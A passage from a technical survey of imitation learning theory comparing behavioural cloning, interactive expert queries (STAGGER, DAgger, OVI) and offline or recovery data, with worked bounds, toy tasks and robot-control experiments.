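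Outside b, each state has one correct action, which is the same at every time step.

| State | The expert's action leads to | Any other action leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Edge state | a random edge state (probability 1 − β) or a random slope state (probability β) | b |
| Slope state | a random edge state | b′ |
| b′ | a random edge state | b′ |
| b | b | b |

An episode starts in each edge state with probability 1/((1 + β)N₀) and in each slope state with probability β/((1 + β)N₁). The expert's actions keep these probabilities the same at every later step. The proofs use β = 8/(H − 8), so the expert spends an average of eight steps per episode on the slope, however long the episode lasts.

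The agent earns a point for each step in an edge or slope state, whichever action it takes, and for each step in b′ on which it takes the expert's action. A detour through b′ therefore loses no points if the agent leaves at once.

The task has both kinds of gap in the data. A small set of demonstrations misses many slope states, and b and b′ are off-support.

### What one label in b′ is worth

As on Loop, the demonstrations never show the way back, however many there are. Guessing finds it quickly on Loop but rarely does here, because Li and Zhang assume at least 10H actions. A learner that tries a random action at every step has less than a 10% chance of leaving b′ before the episode ends.

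Demonstrations can still help a learner stay out of b′ by covering the slope states one by one, but this is slow. Li and Zhang's simulation has 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states, H = 100 and β = 0.08, and gives points only in edge states. The expert earns about 93 points. A learner that knows the right action in every edge state but guesses wrong in every slope state soon reaches the slope, enters b′ and stays there, earning about 12 points.

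If the expert labels b′, the same learner earns about 86 points, because each visit to the slope now adds only one step. Without that label, the learner would need demonstrations covering about 98% of the slope states to earn as much. Each of these states has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a given demonstration, so this would take roughly 530 demonstrations.

The label is so valuable because all 1,000 slope states lead to the same b′. If each led to its own rest area with its own exit, the learner would need a separate label for each, and the advantage would disappear.

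### Paying for each labelled state

Foster and colleagues count whole episodes, and by that measure no interactive method improves on cloning in general. Li and Zhang count individual states instead. They assign a cost of 1 to each state-action pair in a demonstration and a cost of C, which is at least 1, to each query about a single state, so N demonstrations of length H and Q queries have a total cost of HN + CQ.

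Their interactive algorithm, STAGGER (state-wise DAgger), runs its current policy for one episode, picks a visited state at random, asks the expert which action to take there and updates the policy. If the learner chooses among B policies, one of which is the expert's, the gap after Q queries is at most of order uH log(B)/Q, where u is the recoverability. For the same cost, the bound for cloning is of order RH log(B)/(CQ), where R is the largest possible total reward. STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee if C is well below R/u.

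On Loop with H = 100, R/u is about 100, so a query could cost dozens of times as much as a demonstration label and still be worth it. Like Cliff, the new task has u close to H, so STAGGER's guarantee does not help, even though one of the two failures is easy to undo.

### How many labels each method needs

Li and Zhang prove that N₁/160 demonstrations are too few for cloning. Below that number, the data cover at most a tenth of the slope states with probability at least one half. In that case, the clone reaches the slope within the first fifth of the episode with probability at least 0.79. The state it lands in is uncovered with probability 0.9. If so, with probability 0.9 it errs there and never finds the exit from b′, losing the remaining 0.8H points. The expected gap is therefore at least 0.79 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8H, just over half the expert's reward.

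STAGGER has trouble much earlier. At first it has not learned the expert's action in any edge state, so it usually falls on the first step and spends the rest of the episode in b. With H = 100, a state picked at random from such an episode is b 99 times in 100, and the expert's answer in b is useless. Li and Zhang call this the cold-start problem, and prove that after HN₀/12 queries the gap is still at least H/2 with probability at least one half.

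The hybrid algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that disagrees with the demonstrations and then continues as STAGGER does. About N₀ log(10N₀)/((1 − β)H) demonstrations cover all the edge states with probability at least 0.9. The learner can then drive safely along the edge until it reaches the slope, where it errs and enters b′. It usually stays there for most of the episode, so each query, which picks a state at random, has a chance above 0.4 of picking b′. The chance that at least one of three queries picks b′ is about 78%. Overall, the learner matches the expert with probability at least one half.

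The table gives the numbers for 200 edge states and 32,000 slope states, the fewest the proof allows:

| Method | Result | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Too few labels | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| STAGGER | Too few queries | 1,667 | 16,667 |
| WARM-STAGGER | Enough | 1,700 labels and 3 queries | 2,000 labels and 3 queries |

At H = 100 and C = 1, these bounds don't separate STAGGER from the hybrid, but the bound for STAGGER is loose. Each query has about a 1% chance of labelling a new edge state, so labelling even half of the edge states takes around 10,000 queries.

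STAGGER needs this many queries largely because it picks the state at random. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an algorithm that queries the expert only about states far from those already labelled. On the cliff task, a rule like this would query b only once, and a few hundred queries should then be enough. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence against STAGGER's way of choosing queries than against interaction in general.

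Such a learner would still fall off the cliff about 200 times, roughly once per edge state. Li and Zhang's cost model ignores these falls because it assigns no cost to running the policy, although with a real car they would matter far more than the labels. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) counts the states a learner generates separately from the expert's answers, which would show the difference.

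### Results on the task

Li and Zhang averaged their simulation over 200 runs with C = 1. They gave WARM-STAGGER 200, 800 or 3,200 demonstration labels, equivalent to 2, 8 or 32 full episodes.

Cloning improved slowly and still did badly when its data covered 80% of the slope states, because an episode visits the slope about seven times and one uncovered state is enough to leave the clone in b′ permanently. Based on the task's probabilities, a clone with 80% coverage should earn only about 48 of the expert's 93 points.

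STAGGER was slow to cover the edge. WARM-STAGGER was also slow with 200 labels, which should leave about 80 of the 200 edge states uncovered. With 800 labels, which should leave only about five uncovered, WARM-STAGGER needed far fewer labels than either cloning or STAGGER. With 3,200, its reward rose as soon as it had a label for b′. The simulation has only five times as many slope states as edge states, so WARM-STAGGER's advantage doesn't depend on the ratio of 160 in the proof.

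### Results on continuous control

Li and Zhang also tested the methods on four simulated robots (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D), with episodes of 1,000 steps and ten random seeds. The expert was a small neural network. After every 50 new labels, they ran the learner's policy for 25 episodes.

On several of the robots, STAGGER used half as many labels as cloning and did at least as well. The savings were smaller on Ant and Hopper, which are easier. For Walker2D, Li and Zhang suggest that queries would be worthwhile even if each cost three times as much as a demonstration label.

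The hybrid, WARM-STAGGER, had a budget of 400 labels on Hopper and Ant and 1,200 on the other two robots, and used an eighth, a quarter or half of it for demonstrations. At C = 1, it was about as good as STAGGER, and better on Ant. At C = 2, it did best on all four robots with a suitable share of demonstrations, but someone using the method would have to choose that share in advance. The weight C given to a query was also an assumption, since a neural network answered the queries without human effort.

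On Ant and HalfCheetah, where a bad episode usually continues to the end, labelling every state of an episode was much less efficient than labelling one state. On Hopper and Walker2D the difference was smaller, because a fall ends the episode and the expert has fewer useless states to label. On the cliff task, the two methods performed almost identically.

### Learning from a less skilled policy

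A learner that can't question the expert may still have recordings of someone less skilled. In 2021, Chang and colleagues proposed MILO (model-based imitation learning from offline data) for this situation. It uses a few expert state-action pairs and a large set of transitions from a worse policy, and works in three steps:

1. It learns a model of the transition rules from the worse policy's data.
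2. It sets a penalty for each state and action, which is high where those data are sparse. In practice, it trains several neural networks and measures how much their predictions disagree.
3. It searches inside the model for a policy that matches the expert's visits while avoiding the penalties.

The guarantee requires partial coverage. If d(s, a) is how often the expert visits state s and takes action a, and ρ(s, a) is how often the same pair occurs in the extra data, then d(s, a)/ρ(s, a) must stay below some constant for every pair. The extra data must therefore include everything the expert does, but it doesn't have to cover the rest of the task. With enough extra data, the bound on the gap grows only linearly with H.

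On the cliff task, this condition requires the extra data to show that the expert's action in each slope state leads back to the edge. It doesn't involve b′, because the expert never goes there. MILO can then choose the expert's action even in slope states missing from the demonstrations. This keeps the learner out of b′, whereas Li and Zhang's query teaches the learner how to leave it.

Partial coverage can also be hard to achieve. A policy that picks among 1,000 actions at random takes the expert's action once in 1,000 tries, so the ratio is at least 1,000 even if the policy visits every state as often as the expert does. It would actually fall at the first edge state nearly every time, so its data would contain little else.

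Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated robots, with a million transitions from policies that earned between 25% and 66% of the expert's reward. They gave it very few expert pairs, drawn at random from many episodes, because cloning already works on these robots with one full demonstration. MILO came close to the expert on three robots and beat cloning on all five.

They then replaced the extra data with data from worse policies. When the policy's reward fell to about a quarter of the expert's, MILO's score on HalfCheetah dropped from 96% of the expert's to 1%, but its score on Ant only fell from 102% to 99%. With data from a random policy, the Ant score fell to 21%. A policy's reward is evidently a poor measure of coverage, and Chang and colleagues didn't measure the ratio itself.

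More recent methods use such data to teach recovery directly. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives expert data a reward of 1 and everything else, including failed attempts and aimless play, a reward of 0. Reinforcement learning on this fixed dataset can find routes from unfamiliar states back to the expert's. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) argues that cautious model-based methods avoid uncertain states and so never collect the data needed to learn how to recover from them. It adds a separate policy to explore uncertain states relevant to the task, which improved imitation for the same amount of practice in simulation.

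### Recovery data on real robots

Robot demonstrations also contain few recoveries. *RaC* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of episodes.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this omission in *EgoRecovery*. They trained robots on four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes, with 50 successful demonstrations per task. The robots succeeded in 37.5% of attempts from a normal start and in none from a failed position. Adding 300 recordings of people doing the task successfully raised success from a normal start to 45%, but success from a failed position stayed at zero. Adding 300 recordings of people recovering from failures instead raised success from failed positions to only 5% on one task and 10% on two others. The full method, which also uses 50 robot demonstrations of recovery, succeeded more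 often from failed positions than training with the robot recoveries but without the human ones.

Hu and colleagues' method resembles the exit from b′ even more closely. When a robot is about to fail, a person takes over, moves it back to a familiar position and completes the current part of the task. Moving back undoes some progress, but is often easier to learn than finishing from an awkward position, and it allows another try. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always return to the start, it will succeed within three attempts about 94% of the time.

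With five hours of data, the robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of attempts. An earlier system reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations, though on a different robot. In the paper's own experiments, the method also beat HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over but usually continues the task instead of going back.

In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training on recovery demonstrations made little difference. They collected 2,178 failed positions from simulated runs of six robot models, keeping only those from which the task was still possible. OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeds about 97% of the time from normal starts, averaged 23% from these positions. Adding 3,184 human demonstrations of recovery from 413 other failures to its training data raised that average only to 25%. A second model, GR00T N1.5, went from 18% to 21%.

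One likely reason is the variety of failures. Ge and colleagues tested failures similar to those in their recovery data, whereas Liu and colleagues tested ones they had kept out of training. These held-out failures include dropped objects and obstacles that the robot itself has moved into the way, so they are more like a task in which every slope state has its own rest area. Collecting recoveries from the robot's own failures should help, since it focuses the data on the mistakes the robot makes. In *Recova* (2026), several rounds of DAgger training raised average success on real robots from 23.8% to 77.5%, and separately trained recovery skills raised it to 87.5%.

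The cliff task may also make recovery look harder than it is, because nothing a learner knows about other states applies to b′. By contrast, a robot that has just missed a cup is in nearly the same position as one about to grasp it. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) uses such similarities by looking up the nearest recorded states and adjusting the actions recorded there for the difference. This improved on behaviour cloning by 15% to 46% with no extra data.

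In another respect the task is too easy, because the expert knows the way out of b′ without having been there. A person watching a robot may see that something is wrong without knowing the best correction. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses only the moment when the person steps in. The action just before the intervention gets a reward of −1, all others get 0, and the robot learns by reinforcement learning to avoid interventions. In simulations, many of them with experts who gave poor corrections, this method performed two to three times as well on average as the best version of DAgger.

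## Two-step tasks for learners that cannot represent the expert

In most of the tasks so far, the learner could have stored the expert's policy in a table, and it failed because its data were incomplete. A real learner may also have a model too simple to reproduce the expert's behaviour, or lack information that the expert has. Whether the learner can represent the expert matters a lot in long tasks, because a learner that can do so often avoids compounding error by cloning alone, as Foster and colleagues proved.

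### When the learner can represent the expert

Under policy realizability, the expert's policy is one of the B policies the learner can choose. The logarithmic loss penalises a policy for giving low probability to a recorded action. If all B policies are deterministic, a policy that disagrees with even one recorded action has infinite loss, so training keeps only policies that agree with every demonstration.

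The proof treats a whole episode as one example. In this simplified setting, let P be the probability that a policy disagrees with the expert at least once during an expert episode. The policy agrees with all N demonstrations with probability (1 − P)^N, which is at most exp(−PN). The chance that any of the B policies has a disagreement probability above P and still agrees with every demonstration is therefore at most B exp(−PN), which equals δ when P = log(B/δ)/N.

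In an episode without a disagreement, the learner earns what the expert earns. If R is the largest possible total reward, the gap is therefore at most

R log(B/δ)/N

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 policies, 100 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the gap is at most 9.9% of R, whatever the horizon.

Foster and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for learners whose policies may choose actions at random. If the expert also chooses actions at random, the bound has another term that shrinks only as 1/√N and depends on how much the expert's random choices affect its reward.

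#### Where the horizon comes back in

The bound can still depend on the horizon H through R or B. A task that gives one point per step has R = H, so the gap may grow linearly simply because more reward is available. If the task gives a single point at the end, R is 1 however long the episode lasts.

The number of policies depends on whether the steps share a rule. Let b be the number of rules available for one step. A learner that uses one rule throughout has b policies, while one that picks a separate rule for each step has b^H, and the logarithm of that number is H log b. Leaving out δ, the bounds are:

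| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most 1 | log b / N | H log b / N |
| One point per step | H log b / N | H² log b / N |

Rajaraman and colleagues' task belongs in the bottom right cell. In the worked example, each of 21 states needs one of two actions, so b is 2²¹ and the bound is about 14.6H²/N. Their own bound for that example is 9.8H²/N, which differs only in the constant.

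All of this is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, H²e. If a policy makes at most one error in any expert episode, and does so with probability P, its error rate e per step is P/H, so the bound is only HP.

Interaction can't improve on cloning in general when the learner's data is counted in whole episodes, so any advantage must come from extra structure in the task, labels that take less effort to collect, or a learner that doesn't meet the conditions for this result.

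### Errors that more data can't remove

A learner is misspecified if its policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy. Even with unlimited demonstrations, its best policy may err at a rate e per step. The chance of at least one error in an episode can then be as high as He, and the gap as high as RHe. With one point per step, R equals H, so the gap can again be as high as H²e.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that training methods that run in a reasonable time are unlikely to avoid the extra factor of H in the worst case. The paper leaves open whether learners with access to the expert can do better.

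Foster and colleagues found two-step tasks that suggest a benefit from querying the expert. In one, querying reduces what the learner has to represent. In another, the expert's action is informative in a state the expert never visits. Viano and colleagues built on this by asking what a learner needs to represent if it only has to match the expert's reward.

### Policy, value and reward

Value realizability means that the learner's class of value functions contains the expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward for taking each action and then following the expert. Reward realizability means that the learner's class of reward functions contains the true reward function, which gives only the immediate reward.

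A value function can be much simpler than the policy it belongs to. Viano and colleagues illustrate this with an expert that sees a string of n bits and calculates a hidden bit from it by a complicated rule. The expert then presses button 0 or button 1 to match the hidden bit. Both buttons lead to states where the expert earns half a point at the next step. A third button leads to a state without reward.

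A clone has to learn the complicated rule. With strings of 10 bits, there are at least 2^1013 possible experts. They all have the same value function, because buttons 0 and 1 are each worth half a point for every string.

This advantage depends on ties. If only the expert's button led to a reward, the value function would also have to contain the complicated rule. Viano and colleagues expect value functions to be easier to represent in many other problems, but don't claim they always are.

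Conversely, they show that when the expert is optimal, a small class of policies can be turned into an equally small class of value functions that works for their method, even if the class does not contain the true value function. The constructed functions give the highest value to every action the expert might take and zero to the rest.

Knowing the reward function is enough for a one-step task, but with two steps the learner must also know which first action leads to a rewarding state. Viano and colleagues construct a two-step task with X rare start states, where the learner knows the reward function exactly but still has to try an action or query the expert in most of the start states. Reaching an acceptable gap of g then takes on the order of X/g episodes, even with queries.

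The table shows when learning is possible with an amount of data that depends on the size of the learner's class and not on the number of states:

| What the learner can represent | Recordings only | With queries |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes |
| The expert's policy | Yes | Yes |

The middle row is the only one in which interaction makes the difference, and Viano and colleagues prove it with another two-step task.

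### A detour the expert never takes

The small version has three states, which are a start, a detour and an end. At the start, action 1 leads directly to the end and action 2 leads to the detour. In the detour, one action loses no points and the other loses one point, and the episode ends after either action. The expert always goes directly to the end, so it loses no points.

The task comes in two versions, which differ only in which action is free in the detour. The expert would choose the free one if it ever got there. Its value function is therefore one of these two:

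| State and action | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Start, action 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Start, action 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour, action 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Detour, action 2 | −1 | 0 |

Action 2 at the start has a value of 0 because the expert could take the detour without losing anything. The expert never visits the detour state, so the demonstrations are the same in both versions.

A learner that derives its policy from these value functions, giving equal probability to actions of equal value, takes the detour half the time. Once there, it has no information about which action avoids losing a point, so on average over the two versions it loses a point half the time. The average gap is therefore 1/4, however many demonstrations the learner has.

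Viano and colleagues prove this for a broad group of methods that combine value functions and turn the result into action probabilities. One of these is SPOIL, which learns value functions from recordings alone. In 500 repetitions with a randomly chosen version, SPOIL's gap stayed constant as the data grew.

However, behavioural cloning solves this task with one demonstration because it copies action 1 at the start. The same objection applied to Ross and Bagnell's three-state example. Viano and colleagues combined many copies of the task to rule out every method that uses only recordings.

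### The family of two-step tasks

The larger task has X + 1 copies of the three states. An episode starts in one common copy with probability 1 − Xq and in each of the X rare copies with probability q, where

q = 8g/X

and g is the acceptable gap, at most 1/8. As in Rajaraman and colleagues' construction, the start states are rare enough that the demonstrations miss many of them.

The direct action, which leads straight to the end, is action 1 in some rare copies and action 2 in others, but the free action in the detour is the same in all copies. This gives 2^X arrangements of the direct actions and two choices of the free action, or 2^(X+1) tasks. These tasks have only two possible value functions, because both actions at every start have a value of 0.

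Suppose the demonstrations contain no episode from one of the rare copies. The learner then has no information about which action is direct there or which is free in the detour. If the designer picks the task at random, the learner takes the detour with probability 1/2, whatever it does at the start, and loses a point in half of those cases. Its expected loss in this copy is therefore 1/4.

All N demonstrations miss a given rare copy with probability (1 − q)^N. Adding up over the rare copies gives an average gap of at least

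(Xq/4)(1 − q)^N = 2g(1 − q)^N.

So the gap is at least a quarter of the missing mass at the start. With X/(32g) or fewer demonstrations, (1 − q)^N is at least 3/4 and the gap is at least 1.5g, which is too large. Any learner that uses only recordings therefore needs more than X/(32g) demonstrations on at least one task in the family.

For example, with 100 rare copies, each has a probability of 0.4%, and together they make up 40% of episodes. If the acceptable gap is 0.05 points, the general bound shows that 62 demonstrations are too few. The formula gives an average gap of 0.1 × 0.996^N, which falls to 0.05 only after 173 demonstrations. Reaching the same gap with 1,000 rare copies takes about ten times as many demonstrations, although the learner still has only two value functions to choose between.

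This agrees with Foster and colleagues' bound. A clone chooses among 2^(X+1) policies, the logarithm of that number is proportional to X, and the clone can lose at most one point, so it needs at most on the order of X/g demonstrations. Without queries, no method can do much better than cloning here, and the small class of value functions doesn't help.

Compounding error plays no part in this result. An episode lasts two steps, and no mistake loses more than a point.

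#### Why one question is enough

The gap is zero if the learner can ask the expert about a detour state. The answer reveals which action is free there, and therefore in every other copy too. The learner can then choose either action at any start, because it loses nothing on the direct route and knows the free action if it takes the detour. It still doesn't know which route is direct in most copies.

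A learner that picks at random at the start enters a detour in about half of its episodes, so it can soon make this query. Demonstrations don't contain the answer, however many there are. Practice without queries doesn't reveal it either, since the learner can't see its rewards. The learner could find the direct route by trying both actions at each start, but it would have to do this separately for each copy and wait for each rare start to come up.

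One label is useful because it applies to many situations, as with the rest area in Li and Zhang's cliff task. If each copy had its own free action, the number of possible value functions would grow to about 2^X, and the example would no longer show that a value function is easier to represent.

The lower bound also no longer applies if the expert visits the states that the learner reaches. Viano and colleagues prove that SPOIL can learn from recordings when an optimal expert covers these states well enough and the learner can represent the expert's value function. They don't consider this coverage easy to achieve in practice. On the two-step task, it would require an expert that sometimes takes the detour without a reason to.

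### How OVI works

OVI (on-policy value-based imitation learning), Viano and colleagues' interactive method, starts from an exact formula for the imitation gap. At each state the learner visits, the formula subtracts the expert's value for the learner's action from the expert's value for the expert's action. The gap is the average of these differences, summed over the H steps.

The learner doesn't know the expert's value function, so OVI matches values on the learner's states, making the difference small for every function in its class. It does this one time step at a time:

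1. It runs the policy it has already learned for the earlier steps, and records the state it reaches at the current step. It asks the expert what to do there and repeats this until it has enough labelled states.
2. It starts with a policy that gives all actions equal probability at the current step.
3. It looks for the value function in its class that most favours the expert's actions over those of its current policy, on average over the labelled states.
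4. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ), where Q is the value that this function gives the action and η is a small step size. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. It repeats the third and fourth steps K times, takes the average of the K policies, and moves on to the next time step.

The order matters because the states at step 7, for example, depend only on the decisions at steps 1 to 6. OVI has already fixed those decisions, so the states it has labelled still represent the ones the learner will visit. If OVI changed the whole policy at once, every update would also change which states the learner visits.

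On version A of the small task, both value functions give the two start actions a value of 0, so the policy continues to choose each with 50% probability. About half of the runs then reach the detour, where the expert chooses action 1. Version A's function gives action 1 a value of 0 and the current policy an average of −0.5, a difference of +0.5. Version B's function gives a difference of −0.5. OVI therefore picks version A's function and raises the probability of action 1.

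With K = 100 and a step size of 0.083, the averaged policy still takes the wrong action in the detour 8.6% of the time, leaving a gap of 0.043 points. With 10,000 rounds and a step size a tenth as large, the gap is 0.004 points. The extra rounds require more computation but no more queries.

#### The guarantee

OVI reaches a gap of g with a number of queries of at most order

H⁵V⁴ log(A) log(M)/g⁴,

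where V is the largest possible total reward, A the number of actions and M the number of value functions. The number of states and the size of the policy class don't appear, which is the point of the theorem.

However, the bound is very loose for long tasks. With 100 steps, one point per step and an acceptable gap of one point, H⁵V⁴/g⁴ is 10¹⁸. A variant, OVI+, needs only on the order of H³V²/g² expert queries, or 10¹⁰ here, but it needs as much practice as OVI. Another variant reduces both the queries and the practice, but it has to list a grid of possible value functions, which is impractical for neural networks.

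Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning grows much more slowly with the horizon. Whether value-based imitation can match that rate is an open question. OVI therefore has a proved advantage in working with a simpler model, but not in handling long tasks.

The theorem also doesn't contradict the pessimistic result on misspecified learners, because OVI still needs a class that contains the expert's value function, even though it doesn't need to represent the expert's policy. Viano and colleagues leave for later work the case where the learner can represent neither.

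### Matching the reward without matching the behaviour

Viano and colleagues compared OVI with DAgger on the task with many copies, and OVI's imitation gap shrank significantly faster. They also measured how much each learner's episodes differed from the expert's, using the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical behaviour and 1 for behaviour with nothing in common. This distance fell for DAgger but stayed constant for OVI.

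The distance stays constant because of the task's design. The expert's direct route is no more valuable than the detour, so OVI should take the detour in half of all episodes, which gives a distance of 0.5. More queries don't change this because they don't make the direct route more valuable.

OVI's lead over DAgger probably depends on how DAgger stores its policy. With a separate entry for each state, DAgger has to learn the free action separately for each detour. If it used a class of policies that always take the same action in every detour, one label would teach it the free action for all of them, and it would lose no reward even while it was still guessing at the starts. The comparison shows that the two methods have different objectives, but on this task DAgger could achieve the same reward with a well-chosen policy class.

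The constant distance is a drawback for anyone who wants the learner to behave like the expert. The imitation gap measures only reward, so it doesn't reflect a detour the expert would never take. If the reward function leaves out something the expert cares about, such as comfort or wear on a machine, OVI may ignore it.

### Small networks imitating a larger one

Viano and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of misspecification on four standard control tasks from the Gymnasium library: CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum), LunarLander and Pendulum. The expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The learners had two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units.

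For CartPole, which has four inputs and two actions, the expert's network has 4,610 weights and the smallest learner's has 22. The small network is very unlikely to reproduce the expert's action in every state, but it may still be able to balance the pole.

In the main comparison, behavioural cloning and SPOIL received ten expert episodes, while DAgger and OVI received ten rounds in which the expert labelled one of the learner's own episodes. Each method ran with 50 random seeds. With 64 units, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but both got worse as the networks shrank. OVI did best at every size and still performed well with two units per layer.

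The reason seems to vary by task. On CartPole and Acrobot, the two methods that learn value functions clearly beat the two that copy actions, so the choice of what to represent seems to matter most there. On LunarLander and Pendulum, the two interactive methods did best. SPOIL usually lost performance faster than OVI as the networks shrank. This fits the theory, because SPOIL's guarantee requires the learner to represent the value function of every policy it tries, not just the expert's.

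OVI's final policy is a small network, so a network of that size can represent a good policy, but cloning failed to find one. One likely reason is that cloning gives the same weight to all disagreements with the expert, including those that don't affect the reward, and a small network can't remove all of them.

Several details limit how much the experiment proves. Network width is an imperfect proxy for realizability, since a narrow network may also be harder to train. OVI trains a value network as well as a policy network, so it uses more weights during training than cloning does. Viano and colleagues chose each method's settings with 64 units and kept those settings for the smaller networks, and this choice may have suited some methods better than others.

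The version of OVI in these experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. It learns one policy for all steps instead of working through the steps in order, and it performed better when its data included states from both the expert and the learner.

The scoring scale can also make poor results look good. A score of 1 represents the expert's reward, and 0 represents that of a very bad policy. On LunarLander these rewards are 270 and −600, so a policy with a reward of 0 scores 0.69.

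Viano and colleagues see the same problem when a small language model learns from a larger one, because the small model can hardly reproduce all of the larger one's choices. In theory, OVI would let the small model choose one word fragment at a time instead of searching over complete answers. They haven't tested this in practice.

### Practising from the expert's states

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies misspecified learners that can't question the expert but have recordings of it and can practise. One example is a humanoid robot that learns from a person but has different joints. Such a learner will make some mistakes whatever it does, so it has to find out which ones hurt its performance most.

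Distribution matching can do this, but it may have to search an enormous number of paths, as in Swamy and colleagues' tree. A simulator can shorten this search by placing the learner directly in recorded expert states. The learner starts in expert states at the last step and finds the best action there, then works backwards one step at a time, using what it has already learned for the remaining steps. On the tree, it compares only two actions at each of 20 steps.

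Resetting the learner to expert states works well if the learner can represent the expert. If it can't, it may be unable to reach the states where it practised, like a robot that can finish a backflip from halfway but can't get halfway. It may also reach an expert state and then be unable to continue as the expert would.

#### What is possible without further assumptions

If computing time doesn't matter, a misspecified learner can choose well among a finite set of policies. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe STILE, a method that knows the transition rules and picks the policy whose visits to states and actions are closest to the expert's. That policy's gap is at most proportional to the effective horizon times the smallest mismatch that any available policy can achieve, plus a term that shrinks with more data. But STILE has to compare every pair of policies, which takes 499,500 comparisons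 for 1,000 policies and is impossible when the policies are neural networks.

A theorem by Jia and colleagues (2024) rules out a fast method for the general case. For any number of policies up to 2^H, where H is the number of steps, there is a family of tasks on which a learner needs about as many queries as there are policies to get within 1/4 of the best result. With 20 steps, this can be about a million queries. The theorem holds even if the expert reveals the values of its actions. OVI avoids this difficulty only because it assumes a small class of value functions that contains the right one.

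#### The completeness condition

To get a guarantee for a practical method, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues measure how flexible the learner's policy class is, using the reward-agnostic policy completeness error. For a given current policy and reward function, they consider how much the learner could improve if it took the best action in each state the expert visits and then continued with its current policy. A policy in the learner's class may achieve only part of this improvement. The error is the largest possible shortfall across all current policies and reward functions.

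This condition doesn't require the learner to copy the expert's actions. The completeness error can be zero even when the learner can't take the expert's action, as long as it has another that is just as good.

The GUITAR algorithm alternates between two updates. It first adjusts a reward function to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, then improves the policy for this reward by practising from chosen reset states. With unlimited expert data, its imitation gap is at most the horizon H times the completeness error, plus two terms that more practice and more rounds can reduce. If the completeness error doesn't grow with H, the gap grows at most linearly with H.

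On tasks with an absorbing bad state, however, the completeness error can grow with the horizon. This happens on the dry walkway if every policy in the learner's class veers into the ditch with a probability of at least 1% per step. The best action is always to go straight, but the learner can do this only 99% of the time, so at each step it loses value equal to 1% of the reward it could still have earned. Averaged over the steps, the completeness error is 0.053 points for H = 10 and 0.37 for H = 100. Multiplied by H, this gives 0.53 and 37.2 points, the same losses calculated at the start for a learner that errs 1% of the time.

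The linear bound is therefore correct on the walkway, but errors still compound because the second factor of H is now inside the completeness error. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that their condition doesn't capture whether any policy can recover from a mistake, and give cliff-like problems as the example.

### Which states to practise from

A misspecified learner cannot represent the expert's policy, so it has to aim for the best policy in its own class. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that it should practise from states which that best policy visits. Nobody knows this policy in advance, but other recordings, such as attempts by a less skilled robot with the same body, may cover its states.

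How much these recordings help depends on a coverage ratio like the one in the first section, but with the best available policy replacing the learner and the extra data replacing the expert's data. This ratio doesn't involve the expert, so the extra data can cover the states that the best available policy visits even if the expert never visits them.

The test used a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, in a small maze. The expert reached the goal through an upper corridor. In the learner's maze, a wall blocked that corridor and a lower one was open, so the two routes shared only the start and the goal. The expert's route earned 1 point and the learner's best route earned 0.9.

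The experiment compared three learners that used the same expert data and underlying method but started practice from different places. One always started at the maze's normal start, one started in states from the expert's recordings, and GUITAR started in states from the best policy for the blocked maze. Only GUITAR solved the task. Starting from the expert's states didn't help because the robot can't reach the upper corridor, so practising there is no use to it.

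In a second test, the episode ended after 50 steps, so the learner couldn't reach the second half of the maze. The learner again learned faster when it started from reachable states than when it started from the expert's states, but the difference was smaller than in the blocked maze.

In a third test, the learner's robot had different limb sizes and joint ranges from the expert's. Placing it in the expert's poses would have deformed its body, so that comparison was impossible. The learner learned faster when it started from states recorded with its own body than from the normal start. Cloned policies did poorly in all of these tests.

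These results support the theory, but the extra data made the tasks much easier. In the maze tests, the extra data consisted of 100,000 state-action pairs from a policy that already solved the learner's version of the task. A clone trained only on those pairs might have solved the blocked maze without any practice, but the baselines did not include one. They included a clone trained on the expert's data and another trained on both datasets, which show conflicting routes from the same start.

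In the blocked maze, the designers also had to limit the learned reward function's input to the robot's left-to-right position. The upper and lower routes differ in vertical position, so a reward function given the full position could have penalised the lower corridor simply because the expert never went there. Choosing this limit required knowing which differences from the expert were harmless, and a learner in a new situation usually won't have that information.

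The starting states for practice may not need to cover every state that a good policy visits. In a larger maze without added misspecification, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues split the expert recordings into episodes shorter than 500 steps and episodes of 500 or more. Learners that practised from states in the short episodes did about as well as those that used the full dataset, while learners that practised from the long episodes failed to solve the maze.

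## Continuous control, where errors grow without an absorbing state

The guarantees for finite action sets assume that the learner can match the expert's action exactly in most states. But a robot's action is usually a list of real numbers, such as one torque per joint, so an exact-match test will count an error at almost every step. For example, it counts an error if the expert applies a torque of 0.7312 and the learner applies 0.7311.

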